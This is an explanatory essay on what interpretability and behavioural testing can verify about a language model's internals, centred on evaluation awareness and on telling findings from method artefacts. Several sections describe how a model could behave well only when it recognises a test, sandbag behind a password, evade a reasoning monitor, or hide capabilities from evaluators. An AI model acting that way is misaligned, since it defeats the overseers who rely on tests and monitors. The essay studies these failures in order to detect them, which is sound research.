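# What interpretability can verify about a model's internals, and how to tell a finding from an artefact of the method

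## What does it mean to observe or verify something inside a model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. It exists because developers don't write a network's internals by hand. They design a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Interpretability researchers try to recover those mechanisms and describe them in statements such as "this part of the network responds to French text".

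One such statement, "the model believes it is being evaluated", matters to people who test language models for safety. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves during the test as it would in ordinary use, and a model that recognises tests may not. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it has already spoiled some tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's output referred to being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, in which case researchers have to look for evidence inside the model.

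### Weights, activations and access

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are numbers it computes each time it runs. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token gets a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the list into a score for each possible next token.

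A toy version has two numbers in the stream, one layer, and two possible outputs, "yes" and "no". A token enters as (2, 1). The layer reads the stream with weights (1, −1) and gets 1×2 − 1×1 = 1. (A negative result would become zero.) It multiplies that 1 by its writing weights, (0, 3), and adds the product to the stream, which becomes (2, 4). The output weights for "yes" are (0.5, 1), so "yes" scores 0.5×2 + 1×4 = 5. Those for "no" are (1, 0.5), so "no" scores 4, and the network outputs "yes". A real transformer has billions of weights, dozens of layers and thousands of numbers in each token's stream. It also has attention, which carries information from one token's stream to another's.

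How much of this a researcher sees depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where one can only send inputs and study outputs, from white-box access, where one can also inspect the weights, activations and gradients (how much the output would shift if a given number moved slightly) and train the model further. Grey-box access covers the range between these. Casper and colleagues treat training data as a separate, "outside-the-box" kind of information, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes it in white-box access. Saying that auditors had white-box access therefore means little without a list of what they could access. In practice, that also depends on contracts and law.

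White-box access lets a researcher change a model's internal values as well as read them. In the toy network, if the researcher replaces the 4 in (2, 4) with a 1 and lets the run finish, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 2.5, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". The edit affects only that run and doesn't change the weights.

### Every number recorded, none of them labelled

In one sense, everything inside a model is observable. A researcher can record each activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as needed, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But nothing in the network specifies what the 4 in (2, 4) means, and the value 4 is itself partly arbitrary. Suppose we rotate every list in the toy network by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The stream after the layer is now (−4, 2) and the weights for "yes" are (−1, 0.5), but "yes" still scores 5 and "no" still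 scores 4. The rotated network gives the same answer as the original to every input, although its internal numbers are very different.

Something close to this happens in practice. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that transformers trained separately compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. One matrix multiplication per pair of models aligns the coordinates, and directions that steer one model then work in the other without retraining. McCann's models are small, the largest being Pythia-70m. Single coordinates are also not quite as arbitrary as the theory of the transformer suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined evidence that they have some special significance, and tentatively attributed this to a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate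 separately. That may make a coordinate a better unit of study, but researchers would still have to work out what it represents.

Researchers use four main families of interpretability methods to turn the numbers inside a model into statements about it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation during a run, as with the 4 above, and observes what follows. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it in words.

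A simple probe shows where the label comes from. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts, alike except that one version opens with "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each pair they subtracted the evaluator activation from the user activation. The average of the 16 differences, scaled to length one, is a direction v, and the score of any new prompt is its activation multiplied by v, entry by entry, and summed:

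score(x) = a(x) · v

If v were (0.6, 0.8) in the toy network, the stream (2, 4) would score 0.6×2 + 0.8×4 = 4.4. The score stays the same after the quarter turn, as long as v turns too. The 4.4 is an observation, while "The model takes this prompt for real use" is an interpretation that depends on the sentences the researchers chose. Other researchers chose different sentences. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example built around a question that asks the model directly whether it is being evaluated. Both directions are called evaluation awareness, but they may not be the same.

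### When a check counts as verification

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for anything that measures or characterises a system, so computing a probe score is evaluation. A claim about a network's internals counts as verified when it has passed a check that could have failed, that others can repeat, and whose result supports the claim as stated.

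Each of these conditions rules out a good deal of published work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses writing a short description of each feature and scoring how well it predicts when the feature is active. Such scores can be high even on random structure, so a meaningless feature could also pass this check. Repeating a check on different data can also change the result. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an early language model, in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions depending on which data set the example sentences came from.

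A claim about a model also has to match the kind of evidence behind it. Joshi and colleagues use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, that shows refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Papers often treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

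### Four strengths of claim

"The model believes it is being evaluated" can stand for at least four claims, or their denial, and they need very different evidence.

| Claim | In the running example | What a researcher would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Activations differ according to whether the model takes a prompt for a test | A probe tells the cases apart on new prompts, and does so better than on a comparison system that lacks the property |
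| The model uses it | Recognising the test changes what the model does | Changing that information, and nothing else, changes the behaviour |
| This is the mechanism | These components detect the test, and those turn the detection into different behaviour | Interventions at each step come out as predicted, and rival accounts fail |
| A property is absent | The model did not recognise this test | A method with a known record of catching such recognition finds none |

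A network's activations will nearly always carry some trace of the difference between a benchmark question and a real user's message, because the two are different texts and the network computes its activations from the text. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how several sciences use the word "representation", points out that on the loosest reading one's heart rate represents one's level of excitement. Heidari and colleagues found the trace in all six open models they examined. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random test prompt and a random chat message in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That effect is real but modest, and at several layers the same procedure did worse than guessing.

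It is also not enough for belief, because a belief can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* sets out three criteria for representation that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the last of these, but it is hard to do without for a word like "believes". A model can mistake an ordinary request for a test, or a test for an ordinary request. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out that labels recording where a prompt came from do not show what the model took it for. A probe scored against such labels may be detecting whether the prompt comes from a benchmark, rather than whether the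 model takes it for a test.

Even if the information is present, the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and that a probe result should therefore be treated as a hypothesis to test by other means. Heidari and colleagues' results show why. Across prompts, the probe score barely correlated with whether the model's text showed awareness of a test. The rank correlation was always below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction achieved a higher one. Yet adding the evaluation direction to the residual stream during a run made remarks showing such awareness more frequent or more explicit, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

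So steering along the direction can change what the models write, but that doesn't establish that the direction affects their writing in an unedited run. The natural test is to steer the opposite way and see whether the remarks disappear. That test could show little here, because at least 93.9% of ordinary responses already scored zero.

Evaluators often want to know whether the model in a particular transcript would have complied with the request if it had not recognised the test. That question is on the top rung of the ladder, and Joshi and colleagues consider claims at that level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Rerunning the prompt with an edited activation is easy, but it is hard to know whether the edit removed the recognition of the test and changed nothing else.

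Evidence for a claim about mechanism must also rule out rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues call hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence narrows it down to one such class. In their example, looking at two iron filings and weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will.

Evaluation awareness has a rival explanation of this kind, because recognising an exam question is different from thinking that somebody is checking how you behave. Donnelly and colleagues counted the two separately in the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the reasoning mentioned a test question in 34.5% of cases and an intention to evaluate the model in none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%. Researchers who use only exam questions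 cannot tell which of the two a direction represents, however well the intervention works.

Absence is the hardest of the four claims to verify, and the one a safety evaluator would most like to make. Reading the model's output does not establish it. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The rate at which the model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated fell from 11.0% in Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6, which on its own would suggest that awareness was fading. But when asked afterwards, the newer model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one. The follow-up question does not establish whether the model was aware during the test either, because asking changes the input, and a model that recognises a test when asked may not have recognised it while answering.

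An internal reading could fill the gap if researchers knew its error rate. Measuring that rate requires prompts for which the right answer is known independently. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create some by training a model to label its answer with a particular symbol whenever it recognised an evaluation. They then tried probes, Activation Oracles (a type of activation verbalizer) and a method that translates activations into likely words. None reliably recovered the label. A low reading from any of these tools is therefore weak evidence that a model mistook a test for ordinary use.

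## What can behavioural tests not settle, and how much does a view of the internals add?

Suppose two models receive a mix of harmless and harmful requests, some of which carry a marker typical of benchmarks, such as a standard header. Model A refuses every harmful request, while Model B refuses harmful requests only when they carry the marker.

| Request | Marker | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
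| Harmless | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless | No | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful | No | Refuses | Answers |

If every test request carries the marker, the evaluator only ever sees the top two rows. A and B then get the same score, whether the evaluator sends ten requests or ten million. In general, let D be the full record of a test. If two models give each possible response to each test request with the same probability, every record is equally likely under both, and Bayes' rule gives

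P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

The test can't distinguish A from B, so they stay in the same equivalence class. An evaluator who thought A was 99 times as likely as B before the test should still think so afterwards. The test does rule out other models, such as one that answers everything.

This result depends on three conditions: the evaluator sees behaviour on only some of the possible inputs, the model can respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use, and the models under consideration include two that agree on the tests and diverge elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last condition. The model's behaviour only has to depend on a cue that happens to accompany testing, even if the model intends nothing and has no concept of a test.

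How much this should worry an evaluator depends on how likely models like B are. Training can produce them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) discusses models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. But those researchers trained the models to do this deliberately, so their success doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. The test can't show that either, because its results don't change the relative odds of A and B.

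An evaluator who suspects the header can remove it, and B will then fail. But B's rule could depend on something else, such as the style of the question or the tools on offer. A more general remedy is to make tests hard to distinguish from real use. Suppose we mix test prompts and real ones in equal numbers, and the best possible guesser, given only the prompt, would be right 55% of the time. Then the rate of any behaviour, such as refusing, can differ between the two groups by at most 10 percentage points (2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10). If the guesser would be right 90% of the time, the gap can reach 80 points. Nobody knows how well the best possible guesser would do, and if one classifier fails to spot the tests, a better one might still succeed. Even a 10-point limit would allow a model to misbehave on one real request in ten thousand and never in tests, because it limits only the difference in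 overall rates.

### Recovering a hidden state from outputs

Engineers have a well-developed theory of when outputs reveal what is happening inside a system. In the simplest version, the system's state at time t is a list of n numbers, x(t). A matrix A updates the state at each step, and a matrix C determines what the sensors read:

x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t)

The first reading is Cx(0), the next is CAx(0), the one after that CA²x(0), and so on. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives a matrix that turns the starting state into the first n readings. An observer can work backwards from these readings to the state if and only if the matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Engineers then call the system observable. If it isn't observable, watching for longer won't help, because Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese show in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*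 that if n readings can't distinguish a state from zero, no number of readings can. Lall points out in *Observability and state estimation* that no signal processing can recover such a state from the inputs and outputs.

The lecture slides *Controllable and Observable Subspaces* include a two-number system that fails the rank test, which we can picture as a car driving at constant speed. The state is (speed, distance travelled). At each step the speed stays the same and the distance grows by the speed, so the rows of A are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The only sensor is a speedometer, so C is (1, 0), and CA is also (1, 0). Stacking C and CA gives a matrix with two identical rows, so its rank is 1 when it needs to be 2. A car at speed 1 gives the readings 1, 1, 1 whether it has gone 5 kilometres or 500.

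Adding an odometer fixes this, though a second speedometer would not, because the odometer's row, (0, 1), is independent of the speedometer's. The odometer is enough by itself, because its row and the next one, (1, 1), have rank 2. An observer who reads 5 and then 6 on it can work out that the speed is 1.

The timing of a sensor's readings can matter as much as what it measures. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of an oscillating particle whose position is the only measurement. If the samples are exactly half a period apart, the position only changes sign from one to the next, and the velocity never affects the readings. At almost any other interval, two samples are enough to determine the velocity.

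Black-box testing resembles the car with only a speedometer. White-box access is like adding the odometer in that it satisfies the rank condition, because the researcher can read every number in the network. But the car's engineer also knew from the start which number was speed and which was distance. Lall assumes that the observer knows A and C. The network's researcher knows the weights just as exactly, but doesn't know what the thousands of numbers the network computes represent, and observability theory offers no way to find out.

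A linear system is also much easier to extrapolate. If we know how the car's readings develop from the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), we can calculate them for (3, 7) by adding three times the first series to seven times the second. The same method works for every other state, so we need only those two tests. Neural networks are not linear, so a researcher can't combine results on tested prompts in this way to get the result on an untested one.

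In a nonlinear system, whether an observer can recover the state may depend on the input. *Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2* (Glad, 2014) gives an example in which the sensor reads x₁, which changes at the rate x₂ × u, where u is the input. When u is zero, x₁ stays constant and the readings carry no information about x₂. A language model is closer to this case, since a hidden rule may affect its output only for certain prompts. There is also a rank test for nonlinear systems, but according to *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), it relies on smoothness assumptions that language models don't meet.

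Liu and colleagues applied observability to language models by treating the text a model is working from as its state. Anyone who can see all of that text knows the state, so the model is observable in this sense. But users can't see all of it when the provider adds a hidden system prompt. With 100 candidate system prompts, each a single token, the largest group that produced identical text contained about 35% of the candidates in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. When they optimised the user's input to tell the hidden prompts apart, in a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 candidates, the largest group shrank to 1% of the candidates, so some hidden prompts still gave the same output.

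They also built hidden prompts designed to escape notice. In one example, the first sentence of LLaMA-2-7B's answer was the same as under a harmless prompt, but the model then directed the user to a suspicious link. An evaluator who read only that first sentence would have found no difference.

### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

In these examples, models differ in ways that don't appear in their outputs. Mahran's theory adds a limit on the evaluator, who may be unable to perceive a difference that does appear in the outputs. Mahran describes each agent, whether model, judge or monitor, by its partition, which divides all inputs into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. The main assumption is that an agent's output depends only on which group the input falls in.

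In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are 20 solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten groups of two. The judge sends a solution and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from what it sent. Three examinees take this test:

- A full reader notices both the answer and the reasoning, but always replies with valid reasoning and the same final answer as the solution it was sent, right or wrong. It passes all 20 times.
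- An answer-only reader gives exactly the same replies and also passes.
- A reader that mistakes 8 for 3 must give the same reply to both, so it fails on one of them.

Mahran proves that this pattern is general. An examinee that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can pass any test the evaluator can grade, if each question has an acceptable answer. An examinee that fails to distinguish two inputs that the evaluator distinguishes will fail if the evaluator tries both and no single reply is acceptable for both. Passing therefore puts a lower bound on what the examinee can distinguish, but no upper bound. This judge could not detect whether the full reader was hiding its ability to check reasoning.

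So no evaluator that relies on behaviour, however perceptive, can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Looking for suspicious failures can even be counterproductive, because an evaluator who took failure on the judge's test as a sign of concealment would suspect the reader that really does confuse 8 and 3, and clear the full reader that is hiding something.

With a second judge who reads only the reasoning, the two judges can together tell all 20 solutions apart. A cooperative full reader can then prove that it notices flawed reasoning. A full reader that conceals this ability by continuing to reply "valid" fails on every flawed solution, but so does the answer-only reader, so the judges still can't tell them apart. Mahran shows that an extra monitor adds to what a group can distinguish only if it separates two inputs that the group had confused. The second speedometer didn't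 help because it separated no such inputs.

The theory is less informative about language models than its theorems might suggest. Any system that can copy its input word for word counts as distinguishing every input from every other, whether or not it understands any of them. A language model can usually do that, so whether it can distinguish two prompts is usually a trivial question. Evaluators usually want to know what the model can do with the difference. Mahran says that distinguishing inputs is necessary for a skill but doesn't guarantee it. The theorems also assume exact perception, whereas real models confuse inputs to varying degrees. And they show that perfect imitation is possible, but not that any model could work out how to do it.

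### What behaviour does settle

Behavioural tests can still establish that a model has a capability. If a model writes a working exploit for a piece of software, and the evaluators have made sure it could not have copied one, they can conclude that it can write that exploit without knowing anything about its activations. A hidden rule could make a model conceal an ability, but it couldn't make the model display one it lacks. The same goes for evaluation awareness, since a model that reliably picks out tests when asked can recognise them. Showing that a model can't recognise tests, or that it didn't on some occasion, remains difficult.

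Behaviour can also refute a safety claim, since one harmful answer disproves "this model always refuses". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a resulting difference between safety research, which has to show what nobody can make a system do, and most AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do. On that view, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the score of 99.9%.

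Tests can also support claims about failure rates. If an evaluator draws 3,000 requests at random from real use and finds no failures, the failure rate on such requests is below 0.1% with 95% confidence (the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests). This holds only if the evaluator can recognise a failure and the model behaves as it would without the test. That may be enough assurance for a product that faces ordinary users and whose worst mistakes are tolerable. It is much weaker assurance against an attacker who searches for a prompt that makes the model fail.

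Concealment in practice has also fallen well short of the perfect imitation in Mahran's theorem. Mahran cites experiments in which Li and colleagues told models to underperform while a monitor read only their written reasoning and answers. The monitor missed 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about it, and 16–36% when they knew and tried to hide what they were doing. It therefore still caught most of the attempts that the models tried to hide.

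### From visible numbers to a checked property

White-box access removes one limit of behavioural tests by letting researchers see when two prompts that produce the same answer produce different activations. Mahran agrees that this is why interpretability is worth doing, but proves that it is one-sided in the same way as behavioural testing. If a probe gives different readings for two prompts, the model's activations must differ, but they may also differ when the readings are the same, because the probe may have discarded the difference.

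Almost every useful probe discards a lot of information. The probe direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the toy network's stream (2, 4) a score of 4.4, and it gives (6, 1) the same score. Under Mahran's theorem, a reading can prove absence only if it loses no information. A complete recording of the activations meets that condition, but it differs for practically any two prompts because their words differ, so it can almost never be used to prove absence. A reading that picks out one property of interest does lose information, and it can miss that property.

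Checking a property from a model's internals therefore requires a trusted map from activations to that property, as well as access to the activations. Models A and B show why such a map is hard to get. Both process the header, so both are likely to carry some trace of the marker in their activations. The marker affects refusal only in B, so finding the trace doesn't tell a researcher which model they have. One way to find out is to erase the marker from the activations while the model handles a harmful test request. B should then answer, while A should still refuse. This would reveal how B behaves without the marker even if nobody had thought to send an unmarked request, but only if the researcher has correctly located the marker in the activations and erased nothing else. Such experiments may also fail to single out one mechanism.

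Without a reliable way to interpret it, internal evidence can influence a judgement without improving it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports based on outputs, on readings from interpretability tools applied to the small model Gemma 2 2B, and on both. As a control, it included internal readings from the wrong case. Internal evidence changed what the reports cited, but the paper warns that citing evidence doesn't make it valid. It does not claim that access to a model's internals generally improves audits.

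A trusted map would still leave the problem of untested inputs. Suppose Model A computes a refusal score of 2h, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and refuses if the score is above zero. Model C is the same except for one extra unit, u, which is 1 if the prompt contains a certain password and 0 otherwise. Its refusal score is 2h − 3u. A harmful request with the password scores −1, so C answers it. On every test without the password, u is 0 and all the other activations match A's. A researcher who recorded every activation on those tests would find only one difference from A, a unit that never switched on. Activations recorded on tested inputs, like behaviour on those inputs, therefore can't settle what a model will do on others.

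The weights do differ, since C has an extra unit with a weight of −3, so someone with access to them could in principle tell the two models apart. In a network with billions of weights, however, they would have to notice that unit and work out what would activate it, and many harmless units are also inactive during a given set of tests.

Evaluation awareness can be an easier case than a password. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, as B does, that recognition must be present somewhere in its activations during the test, when evaluators can record them. But a model could also behave well by default and misbehave only when it sees convincing signs of real use. The part that detects those signs would stay inactive during tests, like the password unit in C. So even a perfect detector of "this is a test" would catch only the first kind of model.

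Despite these problems, internal evidence can expose things that behavioural tests miss. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a model, concludes that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses, though both face significant challenges. This is partly because a model writes its answers and reasoning but not a probe's results. Mahran proves that if a model controls one source of evidence, and the evaluator checks it against the others, the model can hide only what all the others miss. A probe counts as an independent source to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads. Outside evaluators seldom have this evidence, because third-party access to internals is "currently highly limited", according to Brundage and colleagues.

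Access to the weights can also help when nobody knows what any activation means. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Models that were already performing at full ability got steadily worse. Models that a system instruction had told to underperform got better at some noise levels, and the improvement was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the underlying skill. This method is consistent with Mahran's theorem about perfect imitation, which covers only the behaviour of an unchanged model. A rise in the score is evidence of a hidden ability even if the researcher doesn't know where in the network it lies. The absence of a rise is less informative, because on a harder task the noise may destroy the skill first.

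## How can one tell a finding about the model from an artefact of the tool?

Every interpretability tool depends on assumptions, and if one of them is false, the tool's output can indicate a property that the model doesn't have. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses a fever from a thermometer reading of 39 °C assumes that this kind of thermometer, used in this way, responds to body temperature. If it doesn't, the reading doesn't support the diagnosis, even if the doctor has never thought about that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) uses a similar example to explain why philosophers call observations "theory-laden".

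The evaluation-awareness probe from Heidari and colleagues relies on at least two assumptions. One is that recognising a test shifts a model's activations along a single direction. The other is that, for the model, "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user" differ only in whether they announce a test. But only the evaluator sentence mentions AI, so the direction might partly represent talk about AI.

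### How scientists test instruments they can't do without

In the 1950s and 1960s, Norwood Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and other philosophers argued that theory affects even what scientists see. Kuhn cited an experiment in which people who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported seeing an ordinary red one. If observations depend on a theory, it is hard to see how they could test that theory.

One reply is that relying on a theory doesn't guarantee a result that supports it. Robert Millikan assumed that charge comes in fixed units when he measured the charge of the electron, but his experiment could have shown that it doesn't. Another reply, which Kosso makes in *Observation* (1998), is that the theory behind an observation may be independent of the theory under test. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so using one to test whether objects expand when heated looks circular.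 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how to avoid this by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer.

Researchers can also check a finding with a second, independent instrument. In *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking describes small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts. Skaer mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid with lettered squares so that he could find the same spot again. He photographed the slices with an electron microscope and then with a fluorescence microscope, and the dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures. The two microscopes rely on almost unrelated physics, so Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. He considers the agreement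 an excellent but not conclusive reason to believe the dots are real.

Agreement between instruments supports a finding only if the instruments would go wrong in different ways. Two probes trained on the same prompts would go wrong in the same way. If the test prompts happen to be longer than the others, both probes can pick up on length instead of the property being studied, and they will still agree.

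Temperature is a closer parallel to interpretability, because the first people to measure it had no right answers to compare with. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, explain that we want to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. We need a rule, X = f(Y), to infer X from Y, but we would already have to know X to test the rule. Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol thermometer read 44 °C and a water thermometer read 26 °C.

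Thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other, and in the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault used this as a test that needed almost no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed it: when an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal read 360.5 °C and one made with ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C, so Regnault used air for high temperatures.

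Interpretability researchers can test a finding by repeating the analysis with a different random seed or a fresh sample of prompts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that without such studies, we can't know whether a result describes a fundamental phenomenon or an implementation detail. But instruments can agree and still be wrong. Regnault's air thermometers agreed with one another, but he never established that air expands in proportion to temperature. Josiah Wedgwood's scale for very high temperatures relied on the shrinking of clay, and the critics who attacked it used standards that were just as poorly established. According to the NYU notes, the main strength of those standards was that they agreed with each other.

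### Would the tool have reported otherwise?

A more direct test is to remove what the instrument is supposed to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a dispute between two physics laboratories over whether silicon and certain other elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers watched a screen for the faint flashes these particles would make. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon, but Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched between normal conditions and ones in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at almost the same rate in both.

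This made the data nearly worthless, as in the test that left Models A and B tied, because a result that is about equally likely either way hardly changes the odds. If an instrument instead gives a positive report 90% of the time when a property is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, a positive report multiplies the odds that the property is present by nine. Chadwick could discredit the data without knowing why the assistants saw flashes or whether silicon gives off particles.

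As a working criterion, an interpretability result is evidence about a model to the extent that the tool would have given a different result if the model had been different in the relevant respect. Similarly, a good ammeter would have given a different reading if the current had been different.

To apply the criterion, researchers need a system that they know lacks the property and can analyse in exactly the same way. This system, called a computational null, is the equivalent of Chadwick's blocked screen. It is usually the same network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

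### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that matter to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would shift the score for a class. If a toy classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map.

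"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. That network memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

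The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which sets negative values to zero while computing the gradient, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model.

Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and "gradient × input", gave a mixed result. Both multiply something like a gradient by the pixel values. After researchers randomized several blocks of the network, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the rank correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps had fallen to about zero. The multiplication helps to explain this. A black pixel has the value 0, so the product is 0 whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background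 keeps its outline. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have accepted one from a network that had learned nothing useful.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a map that ignores the model is useless for explaining it, but dispute that earlier tests showed Guided BackProp's maps ignore the model. Each picture in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains only a digit on a blank background. A random network may also respond to the digit and not the background, in which case correct maps for the trained and random networks would both highlight the digit. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the method has to explain.

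Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which a trained network and a random one should attend to different things. For one task they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a particular group. Guided BackProp highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, and both halves when applied to a random one. The plain gradient did the same. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but these are enough to show that Guided BackProp doesn't always ignore the model. Comparing trained and random networks therefore no longer separates the two methods, and Yona and Greenfeld suggest that this check may be too weak to distinguish between most of the methods in use.

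Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a useless attribution method can outscore a good one on these checks. A method scores higher the more its maps change when the model's weights are randomized. Maps of pure noise differ greatly from each other, so a method can raise its score by being noisier.

A faithful map should stay partly the same after randomization, because part of the network's behaviour remains intact. Many networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. If the lower layers ignore part of a picture, the layers above them cannot respond to it, whether their weights are trained or random. Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. Binder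 and colleagues prove that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one to a neuron with random weights.

Guided BackProp did much better than the plain gradient on a different test, which blurs the regions that a map marks as important and measures how far the class score falls. That test has its own weakness, since blurred pictures are unlike anything in the training data. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomization only to check whether a map responds to the model at all, not to rank methods.

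Chadwick knew that no particles could reach the screen, but a randomized network still has its architecture and input, and sometimes trained layers. Researchers therefore have to work out what the randomization removed before they can interpret a comparison with that network.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null test in brain imaging used a dead salmon. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the task.

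The error came from running many tests without correcting for their number. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect about 6,500 false positives from a brain with no activity. A stricter threshold reduces that number, but with so many voxels, at least one false positive is still almost certain. When Bennett and colleagues reanalysed the scan with a correction for the number of tests, the active regions disappeared, as Science News reported in *Trawling the brain*.

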